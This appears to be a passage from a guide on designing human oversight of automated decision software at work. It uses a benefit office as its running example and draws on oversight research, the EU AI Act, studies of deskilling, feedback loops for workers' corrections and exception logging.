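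A caseworker who corrects a running process has no queue of cases waiting for her, so nothing forces her to look at a particular payment. She also gets less practice at deciding cases herself. The role cannot exist if the software acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver can correct it in the moment, although somebody can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, an office whose software pays within a second of receiving an application has no synchronous overseer, even if someone's job description includes that role.

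Reviewing samples suits systems that produce more output than anyone could check live. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, so the feedback changed the assistant only once. The researchers added a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. These made the work less repetitive and less lonely, but the tutors still could not tell whether their corrections mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can supply a missing connection between a correction and its effect. In the benefit office,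 somebody would have to reply to each report and say what changed. The office would also need a way to reopen closed cases, because improving the model does not reverse its earlier refusals.

Setting limits is the role that draws most directly on the casebook of hard cases. For example, caseworkers might rule that the software must never delay a payment to someone who has just left psychiatric hospital. The rule works however fast the software runs and however many cases it handles. But it fails if the software does not recognise such an applicant, so the people who set the limits also need to see which decisions those limits let through.

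An audit can find faults that are not visible in any single file, such as longer delays in one district. Organisations usually think of auditors as compliance staff, but a workers' representative can add what colleagues have told her, for instance that they stopped recording overrides because the form was too long. Whether she can demand the underlying data depends largely on her legal rights to information and consultation.

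One person often holds several roles. A caseworker might have to approve every rejection while the software makes payments by itself, which puts her in the loop for rejections and on the loop for payments. Baum and Laux warn against combining the roles, because someone who takes part in the decisions loses some of the distance she needs to judge the process. They suggest having an independent person at another level of the organisation review the overall pattern, and having the system show the caseworker where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

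### Two minutes per case

Holding the right position does not make a worker effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
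- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or wandering attention may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

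A caseworker might have two minutes per application and have to write a justification whenever she overrides the software. She formally has causal power because the override button works. But if her supervisor usually reverses her overrides, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She also has less power if the right remedy is a ten-minute call to a doctor, which she doesn't have time to make.

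Her clearest problem is epistemic access. In two minutes she can read the recommendation and a summary, but not the medical report and her colleagues' notes from earlier meetings, so she is unlikely to discover that a period of "sick leave" was a caseworker's way of giving someone time. Seeing the recommendation first makes this worse, because people tend to notice the facts that agree with a figure they have just seen.

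She may have enough self-control for any one application. But at two minutes each, she handles 225 in a working day of seven and a half hours, and she will probably be less careful with the last than with the first.

Having to justify each override in writing affects the caseworker's intentions. If the software is wrong in one case in 25 and each justification takes ten minutes, a caseworker who caught all nine errors in a day would spend 90 minutes writing and fall 45 applications behind. One who caught none would finish on time. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make people more attentive but can also stop them overriding an output when they doubt they could defend doing so. The office could reduce this imbalance by accepting a one-line reason for overrides and requiring the same for a random sample of approvals. It could also show the recommendation only after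 the caseworker has recorded her own view. Research cited by Sterz and colleagues suggests that making people think first partly counters their tendency to accept the system's answer, although they like the system less.

By this analysis, the caseworker bears little moral responsibility for the errors she misses, even though her name is on the file. People in her position seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one.

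Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because the answer varies with the setting. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding the weakest point in oversight than for judging whether it is adequate. Here the weakest point is time. More training would not help this caseworker much if she still had only two minutes.

### Layers of oversight and teams

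One way to relieve her is to divide the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework that twenty researchers developed after a seminar in Germany in 2025. It separates the task layer, which contains the software, its users and the organisation around them, from an oversight layer that monitors the task and intervenes. The oversight layer usually has at least three parts:

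| Layer | Who might do it in the benefit office | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A caseworker who checks individual decisions | Stop or change a payment |
| Systemic | An analyst and experienced caseworkers who study a month's decisions | Retrain the model or change the procedure |
| Compliance | A compliance officer, with a workers' representative | Require the office to meet its legal duties |

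People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring the task, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. They can also pass a problem to another layer, which matters to a caseworker who keeps correcting the same error but cannot change the model that produces it.

Gaube and colleagues also break down the requirements for each step. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires someone able to act and an action that is feasible at the time. These distinctions help an office decide what to fix. If the caseworker's screen does not show the medical report, the office has to make it available, but if the report is there and its crucial sentence is on page nine, the office has to make that sentence easier to notice.

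The framework includes a template for recording who oversees what, which the researchers suggest using in participatory workshops. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could fall between two designated overseers. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors. Kevin Baum co-authored the framework, the four conditions, the gate-and-switch distinction and the study of tutors, so the agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

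Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) also reached the idea of shared oversight, by studying how organisations already check decisions. *'Team-in-the-loop'* uses published research and professional rules to examine hospital care in England and Wales. Senior doctors question junior ones about their reasoning, specialists from several fields agree on treatment in meetings, and a named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient. Professional regulators and negligence law add checks from outside the hospital, so a single "human in the loop" poorly describes how this care is overseen.

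AI can weaken such a team without removing anyone from it. Morgan and colleagues warn that a recommendation may end a discussion too early, and that junior staff may never learn to check a task that software has taken over. Teams also have their own weaknesses, since junior doctors sometimes keep doubts, and even relevant facts, from their seniors.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes "keeping the organization in the loop". Its cases concern software that predicts when machines need maintenance. Specialists interpret the output together, adapt their procedures and refine the rules for improving the system. The benefit office could do something similar in a weekly meeting about disputed recommendations. This would build on an existing habit, since the Danish caseworkers already relied on colleagues' notes and advice. To avoid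 the gap found in the hiring case, the meeting would still need one named person who must act on its conclusions.

### When a system moves from advising to directing

Workers' needs change as a system gains authority. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used workplace AI: six doctors, five bank employees and five people in restaurant, recruiting, marketing and supply-chain jobs. They found that AI played three roles:

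| The AI's role | Who decides | What workers need explanations for |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in health care | The worker | Checking the advice against their own reasoning |
| Arbiter, in banking | The system | Explaining the decision to the customer |
| Manager, in the other jobs | The system directs work, or its advice is the expected course | Challenging patterns in how it directs work |

The doctors made the final decision and wanted help checking the system's advice. One radiologist wanted the system to warn when the quality of a scan limited its performance. Experts preferred brief signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations they could learn from.

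The bank employees had to explain loan decisions they had not made. One could only apologize after the system approved one person and refused another in a very similar situation. Two others described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but the system gave staff little opportunity to add this information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker answers for a decision that the system controls. Such an employee may be neither a gate nor a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms. She needs reasons to give the customer and a way to get the case reconsidered.

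Where AI acted as a manager, workers cared more about patterns than about single decisions. One restaurant worker wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. No one could tell from a single shift, but a representative with several months of schedules could. Workers also missed the conversations with managers in which they used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions.

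A system can take on a manager's role without any formal change in who decides. A recruiting director told the researchers that the team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. The director still made the choice, but could accept the recommendation without defending it. The two-minute caseworker is in the same position. To find out whether its software still only advises, an organisation should look at what happens to people who reject the advice.

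The study is small, and each role came from a different kind of work. Doctors may have kept more control because of both their professional status and how their systems were set up. The roles are still useful for tracking one system over time. Benefit software may start by displaying a score, later reject applications by itself, and then start distributing files among caseworkers. At each step, the office would have to reconsider what its staff need to see and what they are allowed to change.

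### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

European law will make some of these arrangements compulsory. The AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

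- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles set out what providers and deployers must make possible for the overseer. A benefit office that gave its caseworkers two minutes per case would struggle to show that it supported them properly.

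Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions reflect causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but contain little about intentions, because the law regulates actions. They also note that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. For example, a caseworker who can interpret a risk score may still not know that the software read the wrong payslip.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, which include both articles. For the uses listed in Annex III, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include employment, education, credit assessment and eligibility for essential public benefits. For AI in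 products such as medical devices and machinery, the National Law Review gives a date of 2 August 2028.

Until then, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation remains an important safeguard. It restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux consider it weaker than Article 14 because its wording concerns only whether a person took part. An office might try to satisfy it with a caseworker who approves everything, whereas Article 14 requires that she be able to stop a bad decision.

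### Green's objection

A legal requirement for oversight may also do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green found that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

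Green's second point follows from this. If a rule allows an algorithm only if a person checks it, an agency can adopt a faulty tool and point to the person as the safeguard. The public worries less, the tool's faults remain, and the agency or vendor can blame a caseworker when something goes wrong. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

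Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people caught automated errors in some studies. They also argue that nobody can judge oversight fairly without first defining when it is effective. Their conditions for effective oversight would help an agency distinguish caseworkers who are well placed to oversee a system from those who are too overworked to do so. Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including the danger that overseers become scapegoats, and propose several layers of checks in response.

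Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. This definition covers approving outputs and correcting them live, but not reviewing samples, setting limits or taking part in audits, which are closer to the institutional checks that Green favours. Green's objection is therefore strongest against an office that relies on approval alone.

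Later experiments partly support Green. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, which gave them a reason to follow any advice that seemed accurate. Real recruiters face similar pressure, and participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before their own view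 of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Other results are more favourable to human overseers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' choices on a measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 by themselves and 0.791 after recruiters had selected from them. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813. But when recruiters worked through the recommendations and then searched by hand, the combined result was fairer than searching by hand alone.

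*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the advice. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it does not show that people reject bad advice from either source. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert.

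Individual overseers also differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges frequently override the algorithm's recommendations and that a subset of judges outperform those recommendations. An agency cannot assume that its caseworkers resemble that subset, but it can test them during shadow running by adding applications with known errors to their queue, keeping the usual two minutes per case, and counting how many of these applications they catch. If they miss most of them, the agency has the evidence that Green asks for and should not count their approval as a safeguard.

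## Designing oversight as a job people can do well

Planting known errors in a caseworker's queue can show that she misses them, but not why. The job itself may be part of the reason. Someone who spends her days confirming that software is right, and never hears what became of her objections, has little reason to keep looking for faults. Two of the four conditions for effective oversight, self-control and the intention to reduce risk, depend on attention and motivation, which a badly designed job reduces.

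### The SMART model

Psychologists use the term "work design" for the content and organisation of people's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, group the features that matter into five characteristics. The last column of the table applies them to the benefit office.

| Characteristic | What it includes | How overseeing the software could lack it |
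|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | Almost every recommendation is right, so the caseworker clicks the same button 200 times a day |
| Mastery | A clear role, feedback from the job and from other people | She never learns whether the payments she stopped were wrong |
| Autonomous | A say over decisions, timing and methods | The software sets the order and pace of her cases |
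| Relational | Support from colleagues, work that matters to others, contact with the people it helps | She works alone and sees file numbers |
| Tolerable | Little overload, few conflicts between roles or between work and home | She answers for errors she had no time to find |

Parker and Knight tested this grouping in a survey of 1,107 workers and again with 709 others. Among 573 people who answered three times, each characteristic predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through feelings such as finding the work meaningful. In a further sample of 108 employees, some of the characteristics also correlated with better performance ratings from managers. These surveys link work design to satisfaction and ratings in general, but they don't show that a better-designed job makes an overseer catch more errors.

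An experiment with a simulated delivery drone comes closer to oversight. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to watch the drone fly and rescue it from ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen always listed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out two, four or five of them, always leaving a correct one. People with only one action available made more correct decisions, since that action was always correct. But they also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with a choice, and these effects grew from one emergency to the next.

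Among the participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Deciding well may have made them feel more autonomous, so the result does not prove that autonomy improves decisions. The benefit of removing choices also depended on the AI never being wrong. If a real system greys out the only safe action, the overseer cannot choose it.

Workers who lose their say in decisions may also find another way to influence them. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who mainly typed information into an AI system and passed its decision on to the applicant. The officers started manipulating what they typed to influence the decision. A bank in that position loses reliable data as well as motivated employees.

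### Checking an AI grader

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four co-design workshops about what overseers want from the job. The twelve participants, half from computer science and half from psychology, all had experience of grading and worked in groups of three. They first had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had given to 82 student answers, using a sample solution. That left less than 15 seconds per answer.

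Most of them tried to grade every answer again and compare the result with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, because they were doing the whole of their old job plus a comparison. One psychologist knew that the task was oversight but slipped back into old habits because the page looked like an exam. When the groups discussed the exercise afterwards, they came up with more selective strategies:

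- Learn where the AI is weak and look there for undeserved points, starting with unusual answers and those with full marks or none.
- Check the students whom a grading error might cause to fail.
- Pick the answers that are easiest or most fun to check.

The choice of strategy affected how people felt about the work. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had graded too strictly, and had a better time. But someone who looks only for overly strict grading will miss grading that is too generous. A caseworker may likewise prefer correcting wrongful refusals to stopping mistaken payments, so the office should decide how much checking each kind of error deserves rather than leave it to personal preference.

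Other participants felt useless, bored or frustrated. Some felt so responsible for mistakes that they would have finished the checking in their free time. Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from these discussions. Overseers want to understand their role and responsibilities, understand what the AI can do and how it decides, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and with the AI.

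In a second session, the groups drew interfaces on paper. The researchers combined the drawings and discussions with the SMART model to produce twelve design considerations:

| Characteristic | What designers should consider | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
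| Autonomous | Choice of when to act; choice of how to check and intervene | Saving an answer for later; sorting and grouping |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers; contact with the people affected; the relationship with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for strange answers; comments to students; a dancing penguin |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear division of work between person and AI | Progress bars; asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting by hand |

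Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged them to grade every answer, and kept only a button for finishing the task. An answer that nobody opens therefore keeps the AI's grade, which moves the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms. A benefit office could use this design for payments, but not for rejections if a person has to approve each one.

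Faas and colleagues offer the considerations as points for reflection because they can conflict. For example, a counter of unchecked answers gives feedback but may also push people back into checking everything. An AI with a human-like manner may make the work less lonely but also make its overseer less critical. The workshops could not show how such conflicts play out in practice because participants did the task once and nobody used the interfaces they had drawn.

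### Three months with a learning assistant

In October 2026, the same research group reported on a working system in which it had tried several of these ideas. This was the study of the eight tutors who reviewed a statistics assistant's conversations with students. Faas and colleagues used action research, which means studying a problem where it occurs, changing something and observing the effect. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks. No researcher belonged to the team that ran the course, which made it easier for tutors to complain.

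By the first workshop, the tutors were fairly content with their freedom and their workload. What bothered them was the repetition, uncertainty about what they were supposed to achieve, and the lack of any visible result. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
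|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Tutors valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Showed tutors comments on their own reviews | It helped, but tutors wanted comments sooner and more often |
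| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors had little need to postpone work, but one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors send a note to a student | It gave tutors a more direct way to correct mistakes but little sense of connection |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions on the basis of the tutors' earlier reviews | The purpose of the work became clearer, but this happened only once |

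The revised instructions told the assistant to explain context more briefly and give away less in its hints. After the changes, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other.

However, seven tutors rated the task as giving them no more connection to other people than before, or less, even though they spoke warmly about sharing conversations. Faas and colleagues suggest that tutors had not minded the isolation while the rest of their job gave them enough contact, and that sharing with peers made them notice the lack of contact in the oversight task. They then wanted contact with students too, which the messaging feature could not provide because the students were anonymous and could not reply. If this explanation is right, scores can fall even when a feature is useful, and an office that relied on the questionnaire alone might remove the feature.

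The tutors also continued to doubt that their reviews mattered. One noticed that the assistant had changed, but it was revised only once in three months, and tutors could not tell from that revision what had happened to a particular comment. At the final workshop, another still wondered whether the reviews would be "valued and considered". This doubt affected how heavy the work felt, because tutors judged their workload by whether the reviews seemed worth the effort.

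### Interface problems and oversight problems

Faas and colleagues conclude that some of these problems came from the interface and others from the oversight itself. Reviewers could not control which conversations they read, an interface problem that the filter largely solved. They also could not see the effect of their reviews. This was an oversight problem, because the reviews usually had no effect for a better interface to show.

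A second oversight problem was that the tutors had no shared standard. One tutor realised that the same behaviour had seemed like a fault in one conversation and a strength in another. The tutors asked for common guidance to make outcomes fair. An interface can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to argue about it, but someone with authority over the course has to decide how much of an answer a hint should reveal and take responsibility for that decision. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides. A benefit office that has kept a register of agreed and disputed criteria already has a first draft of its standard.

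This distinction helps an organisation direct its effort. Without it, a manager who hears that overseers are demotivated may order a new dashboard when the overseers need a reply.

The likely complaints also differ between oversight roles. People who watch a process live tend to suffer from long stretches with nothing happening, and people who review samples from repetition. Setting limits in advance is probably more varied work, although Faas and colleagues know of no study that has tested this.

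Eight student tutors are a narrow basis for conclusions about frontline workers. All of them studied computing or a related field, seven were men, and oversight was a small part of a job they otherwise liked. A caseworker who handles 225 applications a day would probably name workload as her main concern. The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks at the end of a semester, and they received all six changes together, so the effect of each change cannot be separated in their ratings. The researchers sorted the tutors' comments under the five SMART headings, so it is unsurprising that they found all five. They expect the findings to transfer only to similar tasks. Within those limits, the study is convincing evidence that overseers can come to see their work as pointless even when they have a manageable load and plenty of freedom.

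### Losing the skill to check

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a danger in this, because an overseer who takes her standards from a system becomes less able to judge it. A related danger is that experienced workers may lose skills they no longer use.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed this process for a year in a North American hospital system with five sites. New software proposed radiation plans for cancer patients, which have to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

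The software made planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better by the hospital's usual measures. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The first signs of trouble were small changes in habit. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the software's plan looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He had noticed that he less often sensed something wrong with a plan.

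By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. A couple of them took longer than they once had when the researchers asked them to make a plan without the software. This informal exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much skill the staff had lost. The study provides better evidence of how the loss began, in cases where no error occurred and no indicator changed.

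*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients during the 648 later examinations. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, so the AI was not necessarily the cause.

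A few of the radiation staff took their own steps to protect their skills, though most did not. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's plan before they saw it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Both habits make people form their own judgement before they see the software's plan.

After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a log of who had changed a plan, what they had changed, when and why. Only clinicians could read it, they could hide their names, and it was separate from performance figures. The entries contained reasons based on information the software didn't have, such as visa restrictions that affected a foreign patient's treatment. Clinicians said that reading why colleagues had rejected the software's plans helped them stop accepting every plan and kept their skills sharper.

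Staff also used the log to argue successfully against a cut in their numbers. One clinician mentioned 23 violations of dose limits that the software had missed in a month. Job security gives staff a good reason to keep such a log, but also to record the software's failures more carefully than its successes. Managers would need to know how many plans the staff had checked and how often people made the same mistake.

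Ehsan and colleagues worked with the participants to develop a three-stage routine: sense, contain and recover. For example, the software might flag a borderline plan that someone had approved instantly. A colleague would then review it without the AI, and the team would record the reason for any change. Monthly practice without the software would maintain skills, using some of the time the software saves. If benefit software saved each caseworker five hours a week, spending one of them deciding cases unaided would still save four.

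Seven clinicians and administrators and ten people from software development applied the routine to scenarios they invented, and thought it would help. Nobody has yet measured whether it preserves or restores skill. The alert for instant approvals needs the same protection from managers as the log.

### From a worker's comment to a changed system

Clinicians in the radiation study wanted their corrections to improve the software. One physicist suggested that it should lower its confidence wherever staff kept overriding it. Training the model automatically on every override would be the fastest way to do this, but it could also train the model on contradictory corrections. The tutors gave contradictory feedback, and checking it first kept the contradictions out of the model, but the tutors then waited months for a sign that anyone had used it.

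A workable loop therefore needs a check with a deadline. Gaube and colleagues describe who might act at each point in a radiology department. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, and a clinical safety officer looks for a pattern across many. A governance committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for particular conditions and notify the vendor. For the benefit office, a similar chain might look like this, with times chosen for illustration:

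| Step | Who acts | By when | What the caseworker hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The caseworker marks the case and gives a one-line reason | While the file is open | A reference number |
| Sort | A named colleague with paid time for the task | Two working days | Who has the report, and whether the office will correct this applicant's case |
| Search | An analyst looks for similar cases | Two weeks | How many there are |
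| Decide | Caseworkers, managers and developers | The next monthly meeting | Whether the system will change, and why |
| Build and test | The developer or vendor | A date agreed at the meeting | That date, and any delay |
| Confirm | The caseworker tries the new version on the original case | The week after release | What changed, and for how many applicants |

Sorting matters because different people need to handle different comments. If the software reads last year's payslip instead of this year's, a developer can fix it. If two caseworkers disagree about whether a late form should delay a payment, the people responsible for the standard should decide, rather than a developer adjusting a setting. A comment about a case that the software should not have handled at all should also go in the office's exception log.

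The colleague who sorts the reports needs enough hours to do it. If 40 caseworkers each send two reports a week and each report takes 15 minutes, sorting takes 20 hours, more than half of a full-time post. Grouping reports of the same fault reduces the work. The tutors also proposed grouping similar conversations in their own reviews, so that they could comment once on each group. An office that cannot spare the hours should ask for fewer reports, for instance only about errors that change a payment, because people stop sending reports when nobody answers them.

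Workers who report a problem should get an explanation when a change is refused as well as when one is made. A caseworker who hears that the analyst found no similar cases in six months learns something about the software, and can object if she knows of some. She must also be able to override the software and report a fault without penalty. Otherwise, the number of reports will depend on workers' willingness to risk a penalty as well as on the software's quality.

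Participants in the radiation study's final workshops worried that such routines would fade. They suggested building them into existing quality checks and discussing one override log in each clinical round, or in each work cycle of a software team. "The moment it becomes ceremony, we've lost," one engineer said. The benefit office could open its existing team meeting with one recent report, with the person who sent it reading it out, followed by the reply.

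Agencies that buy their software depend on the vendor to fix faults, so their contracts need to include response times. They can still protect applicants while they wait for the fix. Once the analyst has confirmed the payslip fault, the office can send every application with two payslips to a caseworker until the new version has passed its tests. It can also, that same day, tell the caseworker who reported the fault.

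## Handling exceptions

An exception is a case that the automated process cannot or should not decide in the ordinary way. Until the vendor fixes the payslip fault, every application with two payslips is an exception. The office can already recognise these applications, but it has more trouble with exceptions that nobody has described yet and with those that the software processes as ordinary cases.

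### Five kinds of exception

| Kind | Example in the benefit office | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong data | A scanned letter is illegible, or "sick leave" means that a caseworker gave someone time | A check for empty fields, or a worker who knows how colleagues fill them in |
| A situation the rules did not foresee | An employer pays an applicant partly in meals and lodging | A worker or the applicant |
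| Conflicting rules | One rule demands a decision within five days, another a document that takes three weeks | A worker, or a check that compares the rules |
| Low model confidence | The software estimates a high probability that its decision is wrong | The software |
| Hardship | The data and the rule are both clear, but a refusal would leave a family without money for food | A worker, the applicant, or a rule that looks for people with no other income |

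The software can flag low confidence automatically. For the other kinds of exceptions, someone first has to describe what to look for, and often only caseworkers can. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from a risk assessment adopted by more than 30 US states with the notes of the child-welfare caseworkers who used it. The scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about the families. An automatic check for empty fields would have missed these cases because every field contained a number.

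Hardship is different because it arises when the software applies the rule correctly, so a more accurate model will not remove it. The office has to decide who may depart from the rule and by how much. Caseworkers can then use that authority to define a category of cases that the software can detect, such as applicants with no other income whose rent is due within a week.

The list also needs an "other" category, since nobody can anticipate every situation. When caseworkers keep using "other" for the same type of case, they can name that type and ask for a rule that detects it.

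### One case from detection to change

Suppose a hotel cook applies for benefits when the season ends, and the cook's last payslip includes three months of unused holiday pay. The software treats the total as a normal monthly wage, classifies the cook as earning too much, and calculates only a 2 per cent chance that this is wrong. Caseworkers had seen the same mistake the previous autumn and asked for a rule that stops any application in which the latest payslip is more than double the one before.

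The rule sends the file to a named caseworker, along with both payslips and the reason for the referral. She records her own view before the software shows its recommendation. The cook gets a message saying that a person is looking at the application and will decide by Thursday.

The caseworker calls the hotel and confirms the holiday pay. She then finds that one guideline counts income in the month it arrives, while another spreads holiday pay over the weeks it covers. She has no authority to choose between them, so she asks the office's legal specialist, who decides to spread it. The cook cannot pay the rent in the meantime, so the caseworker uses her own authority to make an emergency payment that day.

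| Entry in the exception log | The cook's case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| How the case came to light | A rule that caseworkers had requested | Complaints and spot checks reveal cases that the software let through |
| Kinds of exception | Wrong data, conflicting rules, hardship | Each may need a different remedy |
| Software's decision and estimated error | Refuse, 2 per cent | Shows whether the estimates are reliable |
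| Final decision and reason | Pay; holiday pay covers later weeks | Becomes an entry in the casebook |
| Staff time | 50 minutes | Shows what a review costs |
| Similar cases | 26 refusals last autumn | The office reopens them |
| Change | One guideline withdrawn; a separate field for holiday pay | Lets the office check that the change happened |

If the form allowed only one category, the caseworker would probably choose "wrong data". The developers would add the new field, but the contradiction between the guidelines would remain.

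### Confident errors in an accounting firm

Without the caseworkers' rule about payslips, the software would have refused the cook's application and no caseworker would have seen it. *Transition to Human-AI Work* (Ruissalo, 2024) draws on 66 interviews from 2020 and 2021 to describe how similar errors got through at a large Finnish accounting company. The company introduced a system that predicts the account and the value-added tax (VAT) for each purchase invoice. The system lists predictions below a set confidence level for an accountant to confirm or correct.

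When the system went into limited use in September 2020, wrong predictions were common, and the system marked some of them as guaranteed to be correct. Accountants could not rely on the list of uncertain cases to find the errors, so they went back to checking every prediction with any chance of being wrong. This was slow, but it made them think about why they treated particular invoices as they did, and their explanations helped the data scientists find the faults. The data scientists fixed the last critical fault, in the VAT predictions, in February 2021.

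From then on, accountants checked only the uncertain predictions one by one. High-confidence predictions appeared in a final report that showed the figures without the invoices. Accountants opened an invoice only if a figure departed from the usual pattern, so a wrong figure that fitted the pattern could go unnoticed. Some accountants wondered whether they had begun to take the system's suggestions for granted. Their regular contact with the data scientists ended once the system was in full use.

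Interviews cannot show how many errors remained after that. The company could find out by having accountants check a random sample of the confident predictions against the original invoices. It had also already let them switch the system off for a particular client or supplier. This suits errors concentrated in one client's or supplier's invoices, because accountants can exclude those invoices without waiting for the model to become less confident about them.

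### When to refer a case

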